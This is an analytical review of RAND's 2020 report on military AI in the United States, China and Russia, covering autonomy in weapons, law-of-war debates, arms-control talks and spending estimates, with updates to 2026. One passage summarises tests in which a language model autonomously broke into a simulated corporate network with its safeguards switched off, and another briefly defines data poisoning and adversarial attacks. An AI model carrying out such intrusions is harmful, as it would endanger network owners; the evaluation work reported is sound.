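# RAND's "Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence" (2020): its assessment of the United States, China and Russia

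## How RAND studied military AI and which risks it found

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a study of AI in war by the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization known for its defense analysis. Its seven authors, led by Forrest E. Morgan, compared what the United States, China and Russia were building. They also asked which ethical and legal problems such systems raise, and whether a country that holds back on ethical grounds puts itself at a disadvantage against one that does not. They used "AI" broadly, to mean computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence.

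The US Air Force's Director of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resources commissioned the work and set five questions:

1. Which significant military uses of AI exist already, or should emerge within 10 to 15 years?
2. What legal, moral or ethical issues would they raise?
3. Which uses are China and Russia pursuing?
4. Do ethical or cultural limits leave any of the three countries with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit?
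5. How can the Air Force get the benefits of military AI while reducing the risks?

The team did its research from October 2017 to September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018, but it was not cleared for public release until March 2020. The authors warned in the preface that by then the text "does not capture the current state of the topic", because new organizations had appeared and officials had begun to act on many of the problems it describes.

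### Interviews and vignettes

Morgan and colleagues first reviewed the literature, including Chinese and Russian publications, and assessed the new capabilities under the law of war. They also read classified sources to avoid false statements about foreign programs, but included nothing classified in the text. They then interviewed experts and used the interviews to design an online survey of the American public.

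RAND's team held structured interviews of up to an hour with 24 experts and spoke informally with five more. Of the 24, 17 specialized in AI, five in China and four in Russia, with two people counted under both AI and China. Nine had government experience and seven had military experience. Twenty-three were men. The interviewers opened with broad questions, such as which risks of AI in war came to mind. Two researchers separately coded the answers.

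The experts spent the rest of the hour analyzing vignettes, which were short invented scenarios. Of the ten the team wrote, eight deal with combat and combat support, and two deal with the strategy of a wider war. The first eight include a checkpoint sentry that reads faces, a fighter jet that takes over from an inattentive pilot, and a faked video of an enemy leader taking bribes.

One vignette concerns a missile that homes in on radar. It flies to an area that an operator has marked out, circles there and searches for air defenses. By default an operator must approve each target, but in autonomous mode the missile attacks any target it identifies inside the area. In the mildest version, US forces send several of these missiles, with operator approval required, against a large military installation several miles from any civilian buildings. In a harder version, the missiles lose contact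 with the pilots, switch to autonomous mode and attack any air-defense radar that comes on. The hardest version is the same, except that the target is close to homes and schools. The interviewers asked what could go wrong in each version and what the United States would risk by not using the weapon.

The vignettes are well designed because they separate the loss of human control from the risk to civilians, which arguments about "killer robots" often conflate. Losing the radio link removes the human without changing the surroundings, while the last step changes only the surroundings by moving the target next to a school. An expert who objects only at that last step is worried about the civilians nearby and may not object to autonomy itself. Unfortunately, the team did not code the vignette answers, so there is no count of how many experts first objected at each step.

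When the interviewers asked experts open questions about military AI, the benefit they mentioned most was faster decisions (13 mentions), and the risk they mentioned most was decisions made too fast (seven). When the interviewers asked specifically about ethics, 11 answers concerned a machine making a decision that a person should make, and nine concerned too much trust in the machine. Five experts named no ethical risk.

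The experts hardly agreed on timing. Each defined AI a little differently, and their time frames ranged from the present to 30 years ahead. The interviewers asked five of them when AI would pose a serious ethical dilemma. One said it already did, three said in five to ten years, and one said in more than 15 years.

The team also used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely the experts' answers were related. This statistic is close to 1 when people who give one answer tend to give the others too. It was 0.75 for benefits and 0.13 for risks, so the experts treated the benefits as more or less one thing and the risks as several unrelated things. The risks fell loosely into dangerous errors, a greater likelihood of war, and overconfidence in the machine's results.

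Open interviews are a sensible way to collect specialists' concerns, and 24 people are probably enough to bring up most of them. That is far too few for the counts to measure expert opinion, and statistics on clusters of answers are unreliable with so few people. The experts were not a random sample either. The team chose them from publications, news, blogs and its own knowledge, with suggestions from the Air Force, and did not have time to ask everyone every question. When an expert did not bring up "ethical, strategic, or operational risks", the interviewers prompted with those words. The report's final classification uses the same three headings, so the interviews are weak independent support for it. The clusters in the answers also do not match the headings, since errors and overconfidence both count as operational risks and no cluster is distinctly ethical.

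### The loop, and a setting in the software

Engineers describe a human's role in controlling a weapon as being in, on or out of a loop. The idea of the loop comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who in the 1980s described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side tries to finish before the enemy does. For a weapon, observing and orienting mean finding and identifying a target, and deciding and acting mean attacking it. A semiautonomous weapon has a human *in* the loop and cannot attack without that person's approval. A weapon with supervised autonomy has a human *on* the loop, so it can attack unaided while someone watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon has the human *out* of the loop, so nobody can intervene. A lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, selects and attacks targets without a human authorizing each attack.

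These are often three settings of the same weapon. A semiautonomous missile may already find the target, identify it and line it up for attack, then wait for permission. Without the requirement to wait, the same hardware attacks by itself. Morgan and colleagues wrote that this change may take only the push of a button or a software update. Crews of US Navy ships with the Aegis missile-defense system can already switch from modes that wait for approval to one that does not, which the Navy means for attacks too heavy for the crew to manage. Drawing on safety engineering, Morgan and colleagues also cautioned that the switch is hard to make safely unless the designers planned the controls for it from the start.

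Supervision can be nominal, since a person with half a second to veto an attack can exercise little judgment. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which setting a weapon is in. The RAND report compares this problem to that of chemical weapons, which leave physical evidence and still cause bitter disputes over whether anyone used them. A software setting may leave almost no evidence, which makes any ban hard to verify. It also makes restraint fragile, because the experts expected ethical restraint to loosen once an adversary abandoned it, and if nobody can check, the suspicion that an adversary has done so may be enough.

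The idea of a human in the loop fits weapons better than it fits other military AI. Morgan and colleagues borrow a distinction between autonomy in motion, which covers machines that act in the physical world, and autonomy at rest, which covers software such as image analysis or planning aids. They argue that autonomy at rest is less safe than it looks. Suppose a program sifts surveillance data and flags a building as an enemy hideout. An analyst passes the finding up, a staff officer turns it into a recommendation, and a commander orders a strike. Humans made the decision and carried it out, but the commander may not know that an algorithm identified the building as a hideout.

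### Ethical and legal risks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, rests on treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and the customary practice of states. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military aim, and to take precautions against harming civilians. International law also requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

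The advocacy organization Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons cannot meet these duties. Telling a frightened civilian from an attacker depends on body language and context, especially in cities where fighters wear no uniform. Judging proportionality is no easier, because weighing expected civilian deaths against the value of a target requires moral judgment, not just calculation. If Human Rights Watch is right, existing law already forbids these weapons.

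Legal scholars on the other side distinguish the weapon from its use. They say that almost any weapon can be used unlawfully in the wrong place, but that an autonomous weapon that hunts warships on the open ocean or strikes an isolated base seldom raises a hard question about civilians. The US Defense Department adds in its *Law of War Manual* that the legal duties bind people, not weapons. Critics use the same point to argue that if a person must judge distinction and proportionality for each attack, a weapon that attacks without such a person is unlawful.

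Morgan and colleagues don't settle the matter. The scholars' reply refutes the claim that such weapons are always illegal, but it is much weaker in the case the critics had in mind, a weapon operating on its own in a town. The practical dispute therefore narrows to where, for how long and against what a commander may let such a weapon operate. The RAND report discusses limits on time, area and type of task, among other safeguards.

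Critics also argue that nobody is held accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, and that the law loses its power to deter. If such a weapon destroys a hospital, punishing the weapon makes no sense. Neither its programmers nor the commander chose the hospital, at least not directly in the commander's case, and the law of armed conflict has no equivalent of a civil suit for negligence. Defenders reply that the person who uses the weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon. The Defense Department's manual says that this person's duty of precaution may grow with the weapon's autonomy.

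Critics reply that "using" is a vague word for an act shared by an operator, a commander and a testing office. That is a fair point, though armies have the same trouble with ordinary malfunctions. The hardest case for the defenders is a weapon that passed its tests, went out on a lawful mission and then destroyed the hospital by behaving in a way no one could have foreseen, even though the duty of precaution was fully met.

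Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued from human dignity that a machine cannot grasp what it means to kill a person, and so treats its victims as interchangeable. On this view, even a perfectly accurate weapon would be morally wrong. Morgan and colleagues report a counterargument to the related claim that emotion restrains soldiers: compassion may do so, but fear and anger also lead them to kill civilians.

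"Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence" does not consider a more direct reply to Heyns, which is that an artillery shell understands nothing either. His defenders can answer that a person decided to fire the shell. But a person also decided to launch the autonomous weapon, so the dispute depends on whether a decision to launch counts as a decision to kill the particular people who die hours later. The report meets the same difficulty when it discusses the loop, because someone could call the officer who approved the launch "in the loop" even if the weapon then circles for a long time and strikes repeatedly.

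The ethical risks also include harm outside battle, such as governments using facial recognition and data analysis to track dissidents, or flooding public debate with convincing fakes.

States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983 that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Members can add protocols to the treaty, and the five so far cover landmines and blinding lasers, among other things. In 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, counted 26 countries in favor of a ban on autonomous weapons. China was one, but it defined the weapons so narrowly that its ban might constrain little. Morgan and colleagues expected no treaty in the near term because most major military powers opposed one.

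So far they have been right. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the members' review conference in November 2026 ended without treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled, and talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Support has still grown. Stop Killer Robots now counts 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 26 states that supported a ban in 2018, because a binding instrument could regulate these weapons without banning them.

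### Operational and strategic risks

Operational risks are the ways a system can fail its own users. People may trust it too little, because nobody can explain how a neural network reached its answer and because tests on a closed range are a poor guide to performance on a battlefield. They may also show *automation bias*, trusting a computer too much and accepting its output without looking for evidence against it. Morgan and colleagues cite a US Army study of friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war, which found that a major factor was operators reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Those operators formally had a say over the weapon, so the incidents are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop as the main safeguard.

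Enemies can also tamper with the examples from which a system learns, for instance by adding mislabeled images, so that the system is flawed from the start. This is called *data poisoning*. An *adversarial attack* fools a system that has already been trained. Researchers have altered stop signs, for example, so that the vision software of a self-driving car no longer recognized them. Accidents can also happen without an enemy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged within minutes. Inspecting any single program would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in how the programs interacted.

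The same mechanism could cause accidental escalation at machine speed at a border or in a disputed sea. Each side's systems would respond to the other's before diplomats could intervene, leading to a "flash war" that neither country intended. One of the report's strategic vignettes describes a slower escalation. During a limited conflict over some islands, US leaders let missiles fire autonomously at enemy radars, and the air battle turns in their favor. An AI adviser then predicts that the enemy, guided by its own AI adviser, will probably soon strike every US airbase and carrier group in the region, and it recommends striking the enemy homeland first. Each step looks defensible to the people taking it, and the commander has no good way to check the prediction in the time available.

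RAND identified two more strategic risks. If machines replace soldiers, leaders may go to war more readily, and civilians will bear more of the harm. And because much AI research is public and commercial, small states, terrorists and criminals can get the results cheaply.

The gravest risk is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on *second-strike* forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and allow a country to retaliate. They survive largely because an attacker cannot find them all. If AI could locate every launcher from sensor data, an attacker could hope to destroy them and escape retaliation. Even if the technology did not work, a government that believed its launchers were exposed would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, before it lost them. Morgan and colleagues take this argument from earlier RAND work and present it as a possibility, without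 estimating how likely it is.

### The forecast, and one premise eight years on

Morgan and colleagues considered three futures: AI might advance too quickly for humans to keep control of weapons, stall as it had before, or steadily gain military uses. They thought the third most likely, with significant advances over 10 to 15 years and time to build safeguards "if U.S. leaders are proactive". They excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or surpass people in all areas, because they did not expect it within that period. They based their forecast on the pace of development up to 2018. The experts' horizons ranged from zero to 30 years and could not provide a firmer basis.

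The period ends between 2028 and 2033, so it is early to judge the whole assessment, but one technical premise can be tested now. RAND wrote that machines could not yet find software flaws and patch or attack them "at the level of experienced humans", referring to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

That no longer holds as a general statement. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that had gone through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had favorable conditions, since the testers had switched off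 its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. An attack on a defended military network would be harder.

There are also still limits to what these models can do. In the tests on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the closely related GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

The change bears most directly on proliferation. Morgan and colleagues had already singled out cyber tools as cheap to develop and easy to reuse, and an intrusion that costs $50 in computing strengthens their case. It also weakens the forecast somewhat. On its "Easy" challenges, Irregular measured a rise from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Armed forces adopt technology more slowly than laboratories produce it, and evidence from one field cannot overturn a prediction about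 military systems in general. But jumps of that size leave less time for the "cautious analysis" that Morgan and colleagues were counting on.

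## China: many weapons programs and a narrow proposal for a ban

In 2018, China called for a ban on autonomous weapons while its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), funded research on AI in aircraft, boats, tanks and command posts. Morgan and colleagues asked whether China was sincere about the proposal, and whether the PLA would forgo weapons that the United States might reject on ethical grounds.

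The PLA had published no doctrine on how it would fight with AI, so the team relied on indirect evidence. Much of it came from a PLA procurement website, which listed research projects such as "Bee Colony Drone Data Link Technology". The team also read defense white papers, military textbooks and articles from the Ministry of National Defense, and interviewed specialists on China. It also cited a mural of drones leaving their mother aircraft, attacking an aircraft carrier and flying back, which a RAND researcher photographed in a Beijing military museum in 2017.

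A procurement notice is better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Elsa Kania, an analyst whose earlier work the chapter draws on heavily, also called the sophistication of these weapons difficult to evaluate. She noted that they built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

### Drones, boats and a "digital staff officer"

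China had put most of its work on robotic weapons into aircraft. It was developing several stealthy attack drones, including Dark Sword and Sharp Sword, probably to strike deep inside defended airspace, where jamming may cut the radio link to an operator. Little was publicly known about how they were controlled. Morgan and colleagues inferred from this mission that the drones were probably highly autonomous, and could not rule out that some could fire without human permission.

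The PLA had also commissioned studies of drone swarms, covering problems such as flying in formation, avoiding obstacles and dividing up tasks. In December 2017, a swarm of 1,180 small drones set a record at a business forum in Guangzhou. That display took place in uncontested airspace, so it is weak evidence of how a swarm would perform in combat. Armed swarms still raise a clear ethical problem, because one person can exercise little judgment over dozens or hundreds of drones at once.

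A state aerospace company planned the D3000, a 30-meter unmanned boat that would carry torpedoes and antiship missiles and operate by itself for up to 90 days. Sharp Claw II, a small armed ground robot, could find and track targets but needed a person's permission to fire.

The PLA may have been even more interested in software. It had commissioned projects to distinguish warships from civilian ships in radar, infrared and sonar data, and to combine data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors into one picture that would reveal hidden forces. An article from the defense ministry described AI as an "indispensable digital staff officer" that would help a commander choose when to attack, work out the enemy's main direction and decide which troops to send. But its author thought the art of command might be beyond machines for some time.

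Morgan and colleagues concluded that no known Chinese weapon, in service or in development, was fully autonomous, although a software change could make some of them fully autonomous. This conclusion covers only known weapons, and they had almost no information about many of the drones. They also wrote that the close-in guns on Chinese warships, which shoot down incoming missiles, can probably "function fully autonomously". The two statements are compatible only if the crew can still stop the guns, which in RAND's terms would make the guns supervised rather than fully autonomous.

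Researchers still use the same kind of evidence, on a larger scale. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder reports that the requests range from drone swarms and deepfake tools to autonomous decision-making systems, and that China showed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at its military parade in September 2025. China has therefore displayed counterparts to some of what RAND knew mainly from notices and company plans in 2018, though the parade didn't show whether they work. The digital staff officer looks less advanced, since the PLA presumably would not have invited proposals for decision-making software if it were satisfied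 with what it had.

### Control by the Party

The PLA is the army of the Communist Party, which keeps it under constant indoctrination and surveillance. Morgan and colleagues found it hard to imagine the Party letting computers make decisions when they might produce answers it didn't want. In a small-scale example from August 2017, two Chinese chatbots produced statements that they did not love the Party, and the authorities quickly shut the chatbots down.

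The same distrust could also lead the PLA to favor machines, since a general who doubts the loyalty or competence of junior officers may prefer a system that takes its orders straight from headquarters. Morgan and colleagues thought the PLA's key question would be whether a machine or an indoctrinated soldier follows orders more reliably. They expected officers and party officials to watch either one closely.

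This account of the PLA's motives is sensible, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether the PLA will embrace autonomous weapons or refuse them, because it fits both outcomes. It is more useful for identifying which weapons would be a problem for the Party. The Party can easily accept a machine that stays in contact with headquarters, but a stealth drone that must fly beyond radio contact is much harder to reconcile with central control. China was developing such drones anyway. Later evidence is mixed. CSET's study of PLA contracts from 2020 reported that some officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while laboratories with military ties worked on the target recognition and fire control that such weapons would need.

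### Did China outspend the United States?

Most of RAND's China specialists named money among the PLA's advantages. Beijing can direct huge sums to AI, absorb the waste, and signal its priorities to local governments and companies. One specialist pointed out that the local AI targets published in early 2018 totaled more than double the national goal for the industry. Several also mentioned the state's power to collect data and make companies take military contracts.

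The weaknesses they listed included corruption, poor coordination between departments, entrenched bureaucracies and a shortage of people who understand AI. One thought that the PLA's habitual fear of mistakes could worsen automation bias, presumably because an officer who follows the machine is safer from blame than one who overrules it. Another warned of cycles of boom and bust. Only one or two people made some of these points, so the list is better read as a set of hypotheses.

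Morgan and colleagues illustrated China's funding advantage with US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson's estimate that China spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. They wrote that the US Defense Department, by comparison, spent about $7.4 billion on "all emerging technologies" in 2017.

These figures measure different things. RAND took them from a news story by Pawlyk (2018), *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, in which Jamieson speaks of "total spending" in China. That appears to include spending by companies and civilian agencies, while the American figure covers only one government department and excludes spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft.

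The American figure is also mislabeled. It came from the research firm Govini, which counted AI, big data and cloud computing together. C4ISRNET's *DoD spent $7.4 billion on big data, AI and the cloud* (2017) reported that AI made up only 33 percent of the total, which is about $2.4 billion. Correcting this mistake alone would make the gap look wider, but we still can't tell from a military budget of $2.4 billion how a country's total of $12 billion divides between military and commercial spending.

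Nobody outside the Air Force seems to know how Jamieson arrived at the Chinese numbers, and MIT Technology Review called their origin "something of a mystery". In the CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate only the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development in 2018. They started from the finance ministry's totals for research and estimated AI's share by searching the descriptions of grants and state-funded projects. Because the military's budget is secret, they assumed that as much as all of the science spending the ministry left unexplained went to defense, and that AI received a similar share of it.

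Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, and at most closer to $10 billion. That is the same order of magnitude as the US government's planned spending for 2020. The estimate rests on very strong assumptions, particularly for defense, and they asked readers to rely only on its rough scale. They were more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year.

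Their estimate does not disprove Jamieson's $70 billion, which may have included private purchases of ordinary commercial software, but it undermines commentators' treatment of the figure as a government research budget. The closest to a fair military comparison is CSET's study of the 2020 contracts, which put PLA spending on AI systems and equipment at a minimum of more than $1.6 billion a year. CSET judged PLA investment roughly equal to that of the US military. RAND's specialists may still have been right that Beijing can concentrate money when it wants to, but the spending figures are not evidence that the PLA was outspending the Pentagon.

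### Chips

The specialists' list of disadvantages does not include access to advanced computer chips. This omission was understandable in 2018, because the United States did not begin broad restrictions on selling China the most powerful AI chips until October 2022. It is a serious gap now, because large AI models need many of these chips, and a government's power to direct money to AI is worth less if the money cannot buy them.

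How much this holds back the PLA is less clear. CSET thought export controls might limit the PLA's AI systems, but found that US controls and sanctions named only 8 percent of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers. Some suppliers made a business of reselling foreign components to sanctioned buyers. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) draws on PLA procurement documents to argue for limits. A shortage of computing power would probably hurt some projects far more than others. Software that fuses data from a whole theater of war needs a lot of it, while a drone that recognizes one class of warship needs only a modest onboard processor.

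### The five features

China first called for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in December 2016, at a review conference of the CCW, the UN weapons convention. The protocol would be modeled on the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. China complained that phrases such as "meaningful human control" were too vague for a law and asked for an agreed definition first. In April 2018 it proposed one, under which a lethal autonomous weapon has at least five features. Morgan and colleagues tested the definition on the Aegis missile defense of US warships in its automatic mode and on a loitering munition that nobody can recall after launch. The table applies all five features to both.

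| Feature in China's definition | Aegis in automatic mode | Loitering munition that cannot be recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, the crew supervises | Yes, unless the decision to launch counts as control |
| No way to stop it | No, the crew can | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it engages incoming threats | No, it looks for a type of target |
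| Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No | No, unless its makers let it learn in use |

China's proposed ban would not cover Aegis, because its crew can stop it. The loitering munition is much closer to what most people mean by a killer robot, but Morgan and colleagues concluded that the ban would not cover it either unless it learned and changed its behavior unpredictably. The requirement that a banned weapon kill indiscriminately would also exclude the munition from the ban.

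The scope of China's proposed ban depends on whether a weapon must have all five features. China's wording, that such weapons "should include but not be limited to" them, is clumsy, but the features must apply together. If any one were enough, a rifle would qualify, since lethality is one of the five. A banned weapon would therefore have to be unstoppable, kill regardless of target and develop abilities its makers did not expect. Armies seem unlikely to want such a weapon, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China's delegation also asked for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which would not cover developing or building them.

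Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether China was sincerely worried or wanted credit for supporting arms control while making it meaningless. They saw a precedent for the second explanation. After 2009, China went from opposing the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other states may intervene to stop atrocities, to supporting it while working to narrow its scope.

In a 2022 working paper, China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called others acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of armed conflict. This second category improves on China's 2018 position because it at least puts conditions on weapons that exist, but the proposed ban is as narrow as before.

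### Would China keep its word?

Morgan and colleagues looked for an answer in China's record on other weapons.

- **Blinding lasers.** China stopped producing the ZM-87, a laser that blinds permanently, after it signed the 1995 protocol. It went on to develop lasers that reportedly blind only for a time, and Chinese lasers have targeted US aircraft near Djibouti and over the East China Sea.
- **Biological weapons.** China joined the treaty in 1984. The US State Department alleged an active program in 2002 and 2006. By 2010 it complained only of activities with possible military uses and of China's silence about its program in the 1980s.
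- **Chemical weapons.** China has belonged to the treaty since 1997 and seems to have no active program, but Chinese companies sold Iran equipment that could help to make such weapons.
- **Landmines and cluster munitions.** China never signed either ban and openly produces both.

Morgan and colleagues inferred that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty. The pattern is real but is weak evidence that treaties cause the restraint, because governments tend to give up the weapons they value least. They conceded that nobody can know what China would have done without the treaties. Their best evidence is the ZM-87, a weapon China was already making and gave up.

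Compliance would be harder to check for autonomous weapons than for lasers, because software settings are so difficult to inspect. China might also fail to carry out even a sincere promise. A scholar from the PLA Navy's court system wrote that China hardly reviews whether new weapons comply with international law.

Despite these doubts, Morgan and colleagues suggested that supporting China's proposal may be in the American interest. The ban would not affect any current or planned US weapon, and US policy was already stricter. American weapons must also pass a legal review that Chinese weapons mostly do not face, so any treaty that pushed the PLA toward a similar review would remove a US disadvantage. Once China had accepted some obligation, the United States could press it to accept more and impose political consequences for violations.

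They also proposed to "narrow" the definition by dropping the requirement that a weapon learns. "Narrow" is the wrong word, since removing a requirement brings more weapons under the ban.

Morgan and colleagues do not address a weakness in their suggestion that the United States back China's ban. The ban covers so little that the United States would lose nothing by signing it, but China would also have nothing to violate. The benefit depends on tightening the treaty later, and China could refuse after already receiving credit for a ban. The proposed legal reviews are the stronger part of the case because they would be useful even under a bad definition. The formal recommendations at the end of the RAND report do not repeat the suggestion to back the ban.

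### Eight years of talks

RAND's forecast that no treaty was near has held up, as the review conference of November 2026 showed. The forecast was fairly safe because CCW members decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a treaty however many others want one. Løvold blamed Russia and the United States for the November outcome in a headline that did not mention China.

During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act immediately so that people keep meaningful control over decisions to use force. The members left it to their group of experts to recommend whether the text it is drafting should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The same governments sit in that group, so two more years of talks will not by themselves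 remove any of the obstacles.

The UN General Assembly can get around the consensus rule because it decides by vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that arranged consultations on autonomous weapons in New York the following May. A majority there could also open treaty negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the major military powers could likewise stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons. China's record on landmines suggests that if it stayed out, it would keep building the weapons openly.

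## Russia: robots, information warfare and limited means

Russia had a smaller defense budget than the United States or China in 2018 and had only recently made military AI a priority. Morgan and colleagues expected AI to appear first in the gray zone, meaning coercion short of open war, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the use of proxies. They thought this suited Russia well. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years after RAND published the report, and the war is now the best available test of their assessment.

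Much of the chapter relies on Russian newspapers, state news agencies, manufacturers and officials' speeches. Morgan and colleagues warned that some of the claims "could be exaggerated", so it matters whether a system had a record of use or existed mainly as an announcement.

### Weapons in service and weapons on paper

Russia's best-documented use of autonomy was also its oldest, the active protection system, which detects a missile or grenade flying at a tank and destroys it. The Soviet Union became the first country to build one in 1978. The army fitted it to more than 250 tanks, although it tended to cause damage nearby. Such systems fire by themselves because no crew could react in time. The S-400 air defense system also finds and targets up to 36 incoming threats at once on its own. In spring 2018 Russia began testing software that would combine information from its separate missile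 batteries and radars into one picture and suggest responses to commanders.

The combat robots had a weaker record, and most still needed a remote operator. The Uran-9, an unmanned tank with a 30-millimeter cannon and antitank missiles, could supposedly also fight autonomously. It performed poorly in Syria, where operators lost contact with it when it was more than a few hundred meters away among buildings. Morgan and colleagues still considered it worth watching because the US military had nothing like it, but that is a weak reason, since the Americans may not have wanted one. The only evidence for a "combat module" that would choose its own targets was a claim by its manufacturer, Kalashnikov.

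The most alarming weapon was Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone now called Poseidon. President Vladimir Putin said in March 2018 that it was several times faster than submarines and modern torpedoes. Morgan and colleagues described a drone that would wait within range of a coastal city or an aircraft carrier until it received a remote signal to attack. By that description, a person would still decide whether to attack. They worried that nobody could reliably recall the drone, because communication under water is so difficult. But the same difficulty would affect the order to attack, so the weapon would be unreliable for its owner too, unless it could attack without an order. They also wrote that it had passed its tests. Putin announced its first run on nuclear power only in October 2025, which suggests that the earlier tests were limited.

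Bylina is a command system for electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of enemy radios and radars. It was supposed to analyze the battlefield, pick targets, choose how to disable them and send orders to units while officers watched. Morgan and colleagues called it "fully autonomous", but under RAND's definitions it is a supervised system if the officers can step in. They counted Bylina among the better-documented systems, though their description relies on an article in the newspaper Izvestiya.

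### RYAN and war as a math problem

In the early 1980s the KGB built a computer model called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Analysts continually fed it intelligence. If the result fell below 40 percent, the KGB and military leaders would advise the Kremlin to launch a nuclear attack. They reasoned that a Soviet Union so far behind would have to strike before the Americans did.

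It never came to that, but Morgan and colleagues saw RYAN as an example of a lasting habit. One expert told them that "Russia wants to make war a math problem". They also pointed to newer models that distribute forces and forecast the outcome of operations. Some officers claimed this software could run with relative autonomy in many command centers.

Morgan and colleagues suggested that close calls during the Cold War may have left Russian officers wary of automation bias. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and thought a real first strike would be much larger, so he did not report an attack.

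That is speculation, as they acknowledged. Petrov's good judgment offers little reassurance about RYAN, because he had a single alarm that he could check against common sense. A percentage that falls month after month provides no single moment for such a check, and the 40 percent threshold turned an estimate into a reason for war. RAND's own vignette about an AI adviser that recommends striking first has the same structure.

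Russia does not seem to have handed command to computers since. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that under Russian doctrine, AI processes data and recommends options but commanders make the decisions. The Russian military considers its image recognition fairly mature but its text analysis, which high-level planning software needs, experimental. An earlier digital command system for frontline units went into production by 2018 but had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to jamming.

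### Money, people and competition

Morgan and colleagues estimated Russian state spending on AI research at about $36 million a year, compared with roughly $200 million for the US government. They based the Russian figure on 1,386 scientific projects between 2007 and 2017, on which the state spent 22.9 billion rubles, or about $363.5 million.

The figure is a rough estimate of a real gap. It leaves out classified military research, including whatever Russia spent on Status-6. It also converts ten years of rubles at a single late exchange rate. The ruble lost about half its value against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, so earlier spending was worth far more in dollars and the true average was probably higher.

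Russia was also short of talent. It ranked 33rd in the world for AI publications and 42nd for citations. About 100,000 people left for developed countries every year, some 40 percent of them with higher education, and half of all doctoral students wanted to leave too. The state controlled almost the whole defense industry, mainly through the conglomerate Rostec. This control let the military redirect research quickly, but two of RAND's experts thought the lack of competition could hold back complex AI.

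The drone maker Kronshtadt later became a good example of their worry, even though it is privately held. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Kronshtadt depended heavily on state contracts and in 2021 advertised an aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that the company ever fielded the swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers saw the company heading for bankruptcy.

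Morgan and colleagues cautioned against overstating these limits, because some AI is cheap. One expert told them that "a couple of guys in their basement" could doctor videos or train an army of bots. Russia could therefore continue its gray-zone operations even if combat robots and command software became too expensive.

### Ethics and Russia's case against a ban

RAND's experts thought ethics mattered much less to Moscow than catching up with the United States. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military robotics, said it would be premature for Russia to discuss the ethics while its autonomous systems were so limited. Igor Popov, a retired Russian colonel, complained that neither scientific conferences nor the military press discussed the problems of future wars.

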